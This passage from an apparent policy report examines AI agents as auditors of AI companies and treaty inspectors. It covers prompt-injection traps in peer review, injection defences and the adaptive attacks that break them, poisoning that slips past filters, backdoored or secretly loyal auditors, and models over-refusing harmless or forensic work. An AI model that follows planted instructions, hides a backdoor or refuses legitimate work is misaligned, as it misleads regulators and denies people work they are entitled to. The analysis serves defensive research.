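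*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the trap. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file telling any language model to use both in its review. There are about 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer would almost never use both phrases by accident. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false match among all reviews under the strict policy at 0.0001. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer had only been pointing out the hidden text.

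The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. The conference deleted those reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their authors had designated one of these people to review for the conference. The rejections also punished co-authors who may not have known that the reviewer had used a language model.

The 795 reviews made up about 1% of all reviews, but their share of reviews under the strict policy was higher, because the total includes reviews under the permissive policy. Many violations must also have gone unnoticed. The method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer who rewrote the model's answer could have removed the phrases. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. At a rate of 80%, 795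 matches would imply about 1,000 reviews copied from a model unchanged, plus an unknown number that reviewers had edited.

These figures are also unusually good evidence about prompt injection. In hundreds of cases, hidden instructions in ordinary documents changed what commercial AI models wrote for real users, and the organisers could prove it because they knew which phrases to look for. But these instructions were harmless and fitted easily into the task of writing a review. Models may be less likely to follow an instruction that asks for a false judgement.

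When NeurIPS, a third large AI conference, used the same method later in 2026, some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. When he found hidden text in the first paper he was reviewing, he wrongly assumed that its authors were cheating and rejected it. He reversed the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a discussion online. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without correcting it, though the organisers told anyone who asked not to penalise the paper. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, said the method might remove some bad reviews but would not solve the larger problems of peer review.

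Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and helped develop the method, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews copied from a chatbot.

### From scanners and reviewers to auditors of AI companies

Similar requests had very different effects in these tests. The best malware messages worked in about 35% of runs, while Keuper's short texts determined nearly every verdict of five models. Differences in the models and set-ups may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that the scanner can see the malicious code, which contradicts a comment calling it harmless, while nothing in a paper so directly contradicts the claim that it is excellent.

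Audits of AI companies involve both questions of fact and questions of judgement. An agent can check the logs to see whether a grader received a model's chain of thought, regardless of what is written in a comment. Deciding whether a company's safety testing was adequate is more like a reviewer's judgement, and planted text would probably influence it more.

It is also unclear whether concern for its reputation would deter a company from adding such text. Malware writers risk little because they can publish under invented names. But researchers put hidden instructions into the 18 public preprints under their own names, where anyone could find them by selecting the text. An AI company would have more to lose and better lawyers, but it also has many employees, and one of them could add such text without telling the others.

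Text planted to make an AI refuse may be a bigger problem for these audits than for malware scanning. A software package has no good reason to discuss nuclear weapons, so a scanner can treat such text as suspicious. An AI developer's records contain a lot of it, because developers test whether their models will help with weapons and keep the transcripts. An auditing agent could refuse to read these records even if nobody had planted anything, and a company that planted text to obstruct the audit could claim it was ordinary test data. Refusals already hinder legitimate security work. Cisco Talos reports that in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data during a security breach.

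Keuper's results suggest that a regulator could test an agent on cases that ought to fail before relying on its favourable verdicts. If the agent approves most of them, the audited company has no need to manipulate it. The regulator could then use the ICML method, hiding a harmless instruction in a copy of the records to see whether the agent follows it. It would have to keep such copies separate from the real evidence, or an official might make Auer's mistake and accuse the company of planting the text.

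The ICML case also suggests a weakness in relying on people to supervise AI auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let only a human issue the audit opinion, but an official with a long audit report to approve might paste it into a chatbot, which would read the same planted text as the auditing agent did. The 506 ICML reviewers had explicitly agreed to work without a language model, and 51 of them used one in more than half of their reviews.

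## Technical defences and how far each has been tested

### Training and input classifiers

A regulator can control how its auditing agent reads an AI company's records, though not what the company writes in them. In the simplest defences, developers keep the agent's design unchanged and either train the model to resist hostile text or add a classifier, a second model that screens each document and blocks suspicious ones.

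The training method StruQ separates the user's request from the accompanying data and trains the model to respond only to the request. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that follow the request over answers that follow an injected instruction. The attack success rates originally reported for both were near zero. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites later attacks, tailored to each defence, that succeeded almost every time against StruQ on one benchmark and 88% of the time against SecAlign. Those attackers used the models' weights to search for effective text. An audited company could do the same only if it had the auditor's weights.

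Classifiers have a similar record. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that keeps rewriting an injection, with only the success or failure of each version as feedback. The classifier PIGuard had blocked every attack on a fixed list, but the rewritten attacks succeeded against it 28% of the time.

Classifiers can also block too much. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which an agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. The agent completed almost none of them when either of two classifiers, PIGuard or ProtectAI, was used. In an audit, a classifier that deletes suspicious text might also delete evidence, so it should flag the passage for a person instead.

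Training has nevertheless made newer models much harder to fool with known attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tried 949 fixed injection cases on each of five models without any outside defence. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Fable 5's low rate may partly reflect excessive caution, since the model refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks with no attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

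### Separating the planner from the reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them. It might store an email as VAR1, so that the privileged model can request a summary of VAR1 without seeing the email or the summary. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only if the software can check that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

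In the invented audit of training logs, the privileged model could plan to open every configuration file and have the quarantined model determine whether the grader received the chain of thought. The software would accept only "yes", "no" or "unclear". If a hidden comment told AI readers to skip the remaining files, the audit would still open them, because the model that reads the comment doesn't choose which files to open. But the comment could still make that model answer "no".

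CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, develops this idea further. Its privileged model writes the plan as a computer program before seeing any untrusted data. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks the security rules before each tool call. If an injection changes the address on a message, as in an example from *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the software can block private data from being sent there.

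*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) provides computer-checked proofs about agents of this kind. A useful agent discloses some information on purpose, so Dongol asks whether an injection reveals anything that the same agent could not have revealed with a model that ignores injected instructions. Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar adds no leak, because a genuine request would have obtained it too, but an injection that obtains her password reset code does add one, because no genuine request would have obtained the code.

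Dongol's main theorem concerns software that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Under the theorem's assumptions, injections then add no leaks through the messages the agent sends. The withdrawal has to be immediate because an agent that reads a hostile email and then a secret can leak the secret if it can still send messages. Human approval also has to be specific. If Alice merely approves the next message, an injected message can use up her approval before her own goes out.

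The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that secrets don't affect whether the model obeys it. It also requires a plan made in advance, whereas the auditing agents in AuditBench and Petri choose each step as they go. It doesn't cover an attacker who can see which files the agent opens. An audited company that hosts its own records could see this and might infer from it what a whistleblower had told the regulator.

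### The cost in usefulness

The table gives the main test results for CaMeL and for Progent, which checks every tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. The figures for a single CaMeL agent come from the summary by Narisetty and colleagues, who also tested Progent and work for a company building similar defences.

| Defence | Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Cost in usefulness |
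|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | One agent | None of the kinds it is designed to stop | 77% of tasks completed instead of 84%, with about 2.8 times as much text to process |
| CaMeL in each agent | Several linked agents | 0.2%, down from 12.9% | 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks completed |
| Multi-CaMeL | Several linked agents | 0.0%, down from 12.9% | 24.8 percentage points fewer tasks completed |
| Progent | One agent with a small model | 4.2%, down from 25.8% | 27% of tasks completed instead of 45% |

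The figures for linked agents are averages over five models, and the usefulness figures among them come from a separate set of professional tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the two strongest models lost less usefulness, 13.4 points with CaMeL in each agent and about 14 with multi-CaMeL, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

Multi-CaMeL fixes a weakness that appears when one protected agent gives work to another. In one test, a coordinating agent asked a second agent for data about job applicants, in which someone had hidden an instruction. The coordinator copied a summary, including the hidden instruction, into a message telling a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. The third agent trusted the whole message and also emailed the data to an outsider. Multi-CaMeL sends such material through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner cannot read.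 An audit would need the same precaution if one agent investigated and another wrote the report.

Most of these results come from fixed lists of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which disguised the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already approved. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but they wrote only one such template, and its milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. Ma and colleagues provide better evidence. Of the five defences that had nearly stopped the fixed attacks on one model, only Progent held up against their rewritten attacks.

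The usefulness figures may overstate how well these designs would handle audit tasks. Li and colleagues point out that only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of these results, require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. On their own tasks, which all require this, CaMeL and similar designs were much less useful. An auditor changes its plan constantly. For example, once it finds an old grading template, it has to look for the runs that used it, a step nobody could have planned beforehand.

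Other researchers accept this trade-off openly. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, whose designs for agents "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". A regulator could use an agent with a fixed plan for routine checks and a separate agent with fewer powers for open-ended investigation. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often when the user lets the content the agent reads determine what it does, so the second agent would be easier to mislead.

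### Limits on what an agent may combine

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule for designing agents. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The rule works because stealing data through an injection requires all three. For example, a spam email can make an assistant forward a private inbox only if the assistant reads spam, has access to the inbox and can send messages.

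An auditing agent has to read untrusted text and private records, so it should not be able to change anything or communicate freely. It could have read-only access and no internet connection, and deliver its report only to a named official. Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session, so the agent could research the company online, then lose its connection permanently before opening the company's private files.

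Meta supports the rule with examples, not measurements, and warns that people may approve actions without reading them. It also says the rule is not meant to prevent "lower consequence outcomes" such as misinformation in the agent's response, but for an auditor such misinformation is the main danger.

### Why the verdict can still be wrong

Separating the models and limiting their powers can stop a misled auditor from acting or leaking, but its verdict must still depend on the untrusted material. Dongol notes that an injection in the two-model design can still corrupt an answer, which for an auditor is the verdict. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that untrusted data can determine which branch of a fixed plan the agent follows. If the plan is to report a breach after a "yes" and clear the company after a "no", an injection can change the outcome by changing the answer. According to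 Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly say that it is not meant to prevent misleading text.

A regulator can still limit the damage by asking the AI auditor narrow questions about one file at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and using ordinary software to combine the answers. An injection in one file then cannot affect the reading of another. Suppose 20 files contain evidence of a breach, each also contains an injection that works 90% of the time, and a single "yes" triggers an investigation. If the injections worked independently, the company would hide the evidence in all 20 files only 12% of the time.

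The answers probably wouldn't be independent, because the same comment would tend to affect the same model in the same way each time. The company's real chance could be close to 90%, so it would help to vary the wording of the question or the model that reads the files. Acting on a single "yes" also causes false alarms. If the model wrongly answers "yes" for 1% of harmless files, 1,000 such files will produce about ten false alarms.

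This approach works for factual questions. It is much less help with questions of judgement, because somebody has to weigh all the evidence together.

### An auditor in a sealed environment

Companies may be more willing to open their records if they can be sure that almost no information will leave the audit. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* proposes an arrangement called a Trusted Capable Model Environment. In one example, a regulator and a business agree on a model and a question, such as whether the business stores private user data unsafely. The model examines the code and database and can answer only yes or no.

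This arrangement can run in a trusted execution environment, an isolated region of a processor that hides the data inside it and can prove which code it ran. The proof, called attestation, includes a measurement of the code that changes if anyone alters it. Both sides then have to trust the processor instead of the computer's owner.

A prototype from 2026 runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, in such an environment. The two sides first write a plan that specifies the inputs, every step and the permitted outputs. The steps can include code and the exact questions for the model. Both sides sign the plan and encrypt their data so that only the sealed environment can read it. The environment then carries out the plan, and ordinary code can check the output before releasing it.

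The prototype runs example plans on real hardware, so the basic design works. That doesn't show how often the model would be right in a real audit, or how it would cope with a company that tried to mislead it. Attestation proves only that the agreed code processed the data it received, not that the data was genuine.

The hardware has weaknesses too. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* warns that an attacker may learn secrets from a sealed processor's timing or power use. It also reported in 2025 that the sealed modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips did not keep data confidential while it was in memory, so operators would have to isolate the machines physically and switch them off and on between uses.

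Cryptographers have methods for computing a joint answer from private data, with mathematical proofs that the result is correct and nothing else leaks. But these methods need a precisely defined calculation, and complex calculations require too much computation. A sealed model can handle a question in ordinary language, but its answer is only as reliable as the model. In a small test, Gemini 1.5 Flash checked whether solutions to a map-colouring puzzle were correct. It was right 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the correct solutions. That model is old, and current ones should do far better.

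In the test, models were better at writing a program to check the solution than at checking it themselves, which may be the more lasting lesson. For factual questions, a regulator could have a model write the checking program, let both sides inspect it, and seal only the program. Hidden instructions in the company's files to ignore a breach would not affect such a program.

### One yes-or-no answer a week

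If the sealed auditor gives one yes-or-no answer every Monday at noon, it can leak at most 52 bits of information in a year, even when an attacker controls the model completely. That is enough for a random password of ten lowercase letters and digits, but far too little for a model's weights or the details of a training method. A single bit can still be valuable, for example if a competitor learns from it whether the company has started using a particular technique.

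The limit holds only if nothing else about the answer can vary. If the auditor can also fail to answer, each week has three possible outcomes and the maximum rises to about 82 bits a year. If the answer can arrive at any second of the week, its timing can carry another 19 bits each week, and the yearly maximum exceeds 1,000 bits. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that most systems that control information flow tolerate this kind of leak, with at least one bit per run revealed by whether the program finishes.

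The operator should therefore release the answer at a fixed time and report any failure as either "yes" or "no". "Yes" is safer, because otherwise a company could get a clean result by crashing the auditor.

None of this makes the answers correct. An auditor with a backdoor could answer "no" every week during a year-long breach. All 52 answers would be wrong, but they would leak nothing, because an answer that never changes carries no information.

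Limiting the output also makes errors harder to discover. An official can investigate a list of suspicious runs, but can't check a bare "no". As a compromise, the environment could keep a full encrypted report, which the two sides agree in advance to open in a few randomly chosen weeks. The company would reveal more in those weeks, but the regulator could check whether the auditor had done its work.

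### Appeals and a public ledger

The prototype's designers propose an appeals process for false accusations. If the auditor wrongly says "yes", evidence that clears the company should exist, and the company has a strong incentive to produce it. The company can submit that evidence or propose another question whose answer would settle the matter. The sealed environment evaluates the appeal under instructions that both sides have signed, so neither can use the appeal to extract extra information. With this process, the regulator can use a more sensitive auditor, even though it raises more false alarms.

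Appeals don't catch a false all-clear, because a company that has been wrongly cleared won't complain. The regulator has to look for those errors itself, for example by testing the auditor on planted breaches.

A guilty company could also keep appealing until an argument works. In the experiment in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, explanations without new evidence won approval in 12% of cases. If each appeal independently had that chance of success, a company that appealed ten times would have a 72% chance of winning at least once.

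The designers propose recording every appeal and its outcome in a public ledger that nobody can edit afterwards, so that anyone could see if a company kept rewording the same argument. This would deter abuse only if somebody reads the ledger and can act on it. Limiting the number of appeals would be simpler.

The ledger could also leak information, because the sealed model would write a summary of a few words for each successful appeal. Five words from a vocabulary of 1,000 could carry about 50 bits, almost as much as a year of weekly answers. Limiting the summaries to a short fixed list of reasons would avoid most of this problem.

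### Open or closed auditor weights

Both sides can inspect and test an open-weight auditor before they agree to it, and then confirm that the sealed environment runs the same version. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* argues that full attestation is impractical or even impossible with a secret model. But open weights also let an audited company try thousands of hidden comments on an exact copy of the auditor and put only the one that works most reliably in its records. The company could also compute hostile text directly from the weights, as in the attacks on StruQ and SecAlign.

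Keeping the auditor's weights secret makes it harder to rehearse attacks, but not impossible, because some attacks that work on one model also work on others. Both sides would also have to trust the auditor's developer. The regulator would worry that the model might secretly favour the company, and the company would worry that the model might signal company secrets to a competitor.

Inspecting an auditor's weights is of limited use, because nobody can yet certify from them that a large model has no backdoor or secret loyalty. But a company could already rehearse attacks on an auditor whose weights are public. Secret weights therefore look better for a regulator that can require companies to accept its choice of auditor, provided that an independent laboratory can examine the weights confidentially. Two parties with no developer they both trust may have to use an open model.

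A regulator could also name ten open models in advance and pick one at random after the company has handed over its records. The company could test injections on all ten, but one that fooled only seven would fail 30% of the time and leave the regulator with evidence of an attempted deception. Random selection wouldn't help much if one injection could fool all ten. Nobody appears to have tested the idea.

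### Signed weights and training records

The defences so far mainly concern what an auditor reads and what it can do. Backdoors and secret loyalties enter earlier, during the model's development. Banerjee and Aarne propose several measures to prevent tampering at that stage or leave evidence of it.

Some defences rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file that change if anyone alters it. A regulator could record the hash of the auditor it tested and regularly check that the model in use still matches. It should also check the model's background instructions, since Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker could put a backdoor's trigger in them without changing the weights. These checks are reliable, but a model that already had a backdoor when the regulator tested it would still match its hash.

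Hashes are less useful during training because the weights keep changing. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making training runs exactly repeatable, so that an outsider could rerun one and compare the results. Developers could also save a full record of every training step, but this would probably take too much storage. Both ideas need more research.

For training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording where and when developers collected each web page and which model generated each piece of artificial text. Recording the model would help guard against subliminal learning between related models. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people for any change, and a log of every filter applied. These records wouldn't reveal which documents are poisoned, but they could help investigators trace the poison to its source after an incident.

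Filtering out poisoned documents before training is very difficult. Suppose 250 of them are enough to plant a backdoor and a filter catches 99.9%. An attacker would then need to plant 250,000 documents for 250 to get through. In Banerjee and Aarne's example of a training set with 100 trillion tokens, that is only about 0.0003% of the text. An insider who knew how the filter worked could write documents that pass it, and might still need only 250. If the filter also wrongly removed 0.1% of the clean text, the developer would lose 100 billion tokens.

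Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep the details of their filters secret, even from most of their own staff. They also suggest planting known malicious examples. If the filter misses them, someone may have tampered with it. Monitoring can at least catch some blatant poison, as it did in Lamerton and Roger's experiment.

Requiring several people to approve each change would make it harder for one employee to plant a secret loyalty. It is weaker against senior executives, who, as Banerjee and Aarne note, can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. A regulator could keep its own copies of the hashes and approval records, so nobody at the company could rewrite them later.

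Apart from hashes, these are mostly proposals without published tests against AI sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise such tests, with intelligence agencies trying to break into AI companies' systems and private security firms trying to poison models on separate test equipment. They admit they don't know how to test poisoning in pre-training, because later training might remove the backdoor and a successful attack could ruin a very expensive model.

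### Defences against the four weaknesses

The table shows how each defence would affect an auditing agent. The agent's verdict can still be wrong with a defence listed as limiting leaks.

| Defence | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Backdoors | Secret loyalties | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against attacks | Blocks many known attacks | Blocks many known attacks | Little or no help | Little or no help | Benchmarks; adaptive attacks broke many methods |
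| Input classifiers | Block familiar attacks | Block familiar attacks | Miss triggers that look ordinary | Little or no help | Benchmarks, including adaptive tests |
| Separate planner and reader | Limits leaks and actions | Limits leaks and actions | Little help if the planner is compromised | Little help if the planner is compromised | Proofs for fixed plans; benchmarks, mostly with fixed attacks |
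| At most two of Meta's three properties | Limits leaks and actions | Limits leaks and actions | Limits leaks and actions | Limits leaks and actions | Reasoning and examples |
| Sealed environment with limited output | Limits leaks | Limits leaks | Limits leaks | Limits leaks | Prototype; the cap on leaks follows from arithmetic |
| Signed weights and training records | No help | No help | Detect swapped weights and help trace poison | Detect swapped weights and help trace poison | Established cryptography for hashes; otherwise proposals |
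| Monitoring of training data | No help | No help | Catches obvious poison | Catches obvious poison | Small experiments |
| Second auditor from another developer | Helps if the attack fails on one of them | Helps if the attack fails on one of them | Helps unless both have the same backdoor | Helps unless both serve the same principal | Tests of AI judges, not of full audits |

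## Using AI auditors for company audits and international verification

### AI inspectors for treaties

Countries that agreed to limit AI development would need to check one another's compliance, which could mean examining a rival's models, training data and code. The inspected country would worry that the inspectors might steal them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of inspector for this work.

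Fixed tests run only the checks their developers wrote in advance, so the developers have to foresee how a country might cheat. Human inspectors can design new tests based on what they find, but they can't forget the secrets they see. An AI auditor could also adapt its tests to what it finds, and its operators could then wipe its memory.

Wiping works because a language model's weights don't change while it reads. Everything it learns during an inspection is in its working text and files, which the operators can delete. The two countries would still have to make sure that no copy survived and that the auditor's answer revealed no secrets. Running the auditor in a sealed environment is meant to ensure both.

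But a wiped auditor can't learn from experience. If a hidden instruction fools it once, the same instruction will probably fool every fresh copy, whereas a human inspector might grow suspicious after several odd visits. If the countries later disagreed about a verdict, nobody could ask the auditor what it had seen.

In mid-2025, Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work, and expected logistical and cybersecurity problems. Agents have since become much better at long software tasks, so capability is now less of an obstacle, but security is still a serious one. In their scenarios, a government may work with its chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies to deceive the inspector, which would make it a far stronger opponent than the participants in a prompt-injection competition.

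They therefore worked out their technical plans for fixed tests, in case neither human nor AI auditors were available. The plans have six largely independent layers. Three rely on security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. An AI auditor could help analyse the technical data, and if someone fooled it, the human sources might still expose a violation.

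Those human sources may become scarcer. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them could have reported a violation. If AI takes over most of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report one. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries could require the AIs doing this engineering to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it could become whistleblowers.

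*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also says that an AI system both sides trust to evaluate models would be very valuable, but that this depends on the technology developing favourably.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives people a larger role. The researchers consider purely automated checks somewhat less trustworthy for the inspecting country than a human assessor with the same tools. People could fill in while the automated checks are still being developed, challenge their results, investigate anything that looks wrong, and make the final judgement. Harack and colleagues doubt that a person could add much to checking an enormous training set, but expect people to be more useful with shorter documents, such as a plan for how a country will use a model.

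Wiping an AI auditor's memory is easy compared with the drastic measures needed to stop human assessors from leaking secrets. Each assessor would send out only one yes-or-no answer per judgement, perhaps using a flag visible from outside the building. Afterwards, a treaty might ban assessors from working for any government or leading AI company for several years. In the most sensitive cases, they might have to live in an isolated location for years, although Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations.

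### Assurance levels for company audits

Company audits can be less demanding than treaty inspections, depending on how much deception the auditor has to rule out. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Duration | Cost | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Access to one system through its programming interface, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
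| AAL-2 | Partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of logs, and staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Full access to all models, training data and relevant decisions | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring system, or collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4 | The same, plus checks of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

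The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At AAL-1 the auditor largely trusts what the company tells it, so a favourable report means little if the company is lying.

AAL-4 is meant to hold up even if a company with large resources tries as hard as it can to cheat. It would require logs that nobody can alter undetected and chips that can prove what software they ran. Inspectors would destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Several separately chosen teams would check the company's claims, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing stolen models or unaccounted computing power. Other specialists would attack the verification system to look for weaknesses. In January 2026 the paper described AAL-4 as infeasible for the time being, but said it might become possible in late 2027 if major investment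 began soon.

AI auditors could make audits at every level faster, but they wouldn't raise the level by themselves. An agent that reads every log perfectly will still miss a training run that the company left out of the logs. It also won't notice an employee carrying a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick, one of the paper's examples of a small action with large consequences.

At AAL-4, the teams must also have no shared dependencies. If they all used the same AI model as their auditor, that model would be an important shared dependency, so this rule would probably require them to use different models. The attacks on the verification system would also have to include determined attempts to fool each AI auditor.

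### Three questions about independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander judge an audit's independence by three questions, each with a grade from 0 to 3.

- Who controls the auditor? An agent that reviews its own work gets 0, and an auditor that an outside party such as a regulator appoints and pays gets 3, provided that it has enforceable rights of access.
- What does the auditor share with the target? An auditor with the same model, tools and hosting gets 0. A 3 requires an auditor with no AI components in common with the target, such as a set of models from several vendors or a fixed program.
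- Who could have altered the evidence? The target's own account of its behaviour gets 0, and ordinary logs that the provider controls get 1. Records get 3 if they come from hardware that can prove how it produced them.

The whole audit gets the lowest of the three grades, because a dishonest company can attack whichever part is weakest. If the auditor's developer won't disclose what the auditor has in common with the target, the second grade can't be higher than 1.

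Suppose a developer has a separate internal team audit its model, using another copy of the same model and the company's own logs. The audit scores 1 for control because the team belongs to the same organisation, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence. Its overall score is 0, the same as if the model had reviewed itself.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate how often different audits would find and report a fault the target had missed. They consider four kinds of fault in a purchasing system: a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice, a log rewritten afterwards, and secret coordination between auditor and target. The table applies their figures to audits of an AI developer and shows the result for whichever kind of fault is hardest to catch.

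| Audit | Control, components, evidence | Faults found and reported, hardest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's team, same model, developer's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% |
| Developer's team, unrelated auditor, hardware-backed records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, unrelated to the target, developer's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 0% |

The results are zero because someone at the company can rewrite its logs without leaving a trace. When faults do leave a trace, the developer's own audit with the same model succeeds 5.9% of the time.

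These numbers come from assumptions about correlated mistakes and honest reporting, not from measurements of real audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander find that the 5.9% could range from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible assumptions. The third audit does much better than the second because they assume an unrelated auditor catches 85.9% of the hardest faults that the target missed, while one with the same model catches only 9.9%. This advantage outweighs the internal team's lower reporting rate, which they assume is 60% of the faults it catches, compared with 90% for an outside firm. But an unrelated model helps little if the developer is willing to bury the findings. If the internal team reported only 10% of the faults it catches, the third audit's result would fall to 8.6%, slightly below the outside firm's.

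Existing rules mostly address only part of this. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but doesn't require that anyone be able to detect tampering. New York City requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, but its definition of independence considers only who the auditor is, so a company could satisfy it with an auditor that runs on the same model as the hiring tool.

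### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a real example of a developer's model reviewing the developer's work. In a short section near the end of the report's discussion of misalignment, Claude reviews Anthropic's assessment of the risk. The review might catch errors in the reasoning, but it would score poorly on all three questions.

Anthropic also asked for an outside opinion from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

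Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The conclusion is therefore temporary, since each new model may be more capable.

They were much less satisfied with the evidence, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had also seen examples, which Anthropic left out of the public version, that suggested its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. An AI auditor with access only to the public report would have lacked this information.

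The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say its comments led only to minor changes and altered none of their conclusions. Even so, that right could discourage a reviewer from writing something the company might block.

METR had better terms for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and could redact confidential material, but METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In a companion assessment,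 METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster, so readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Gyges (2026) nevertheless argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. The last objection is the most serious for any auditor, because one that depends on the company's permission can lose its access just when it finds something important. The reviews show that METR can still criticise a company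 that grants it access, but not what would happen if its findings threatened a major release.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Even a more independent auditor would have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about this that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. An AI auditor could check whether Anthropic ran the tests it reported. It might sound more certain than METR about whether those tests justify the conclusion, but it would have no better method for deciding.

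### When a government audits models for loyalty to itself

Ghanem and Al-Bander give their highest grade for control to an auditor that a regulator appoints. This makes sense when testing whether a model favours its developer, because a regulator is usually independent of the companies it audits. But when testing whether a model is secretly loyal to the government, a government auditor is closer to reviewing its own work and deserves a much lower grade.

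The conflict matters because senior officials are among the people an AI is most likely to be secretly loyal to. A government that had arranged such a loyalty, or discovered one that suited it, would have good reason to report that it found nothing. It could also use what it learned from the audit to hide the loyalty better. Even honest auditors might have to report their findings to the person the model serves.

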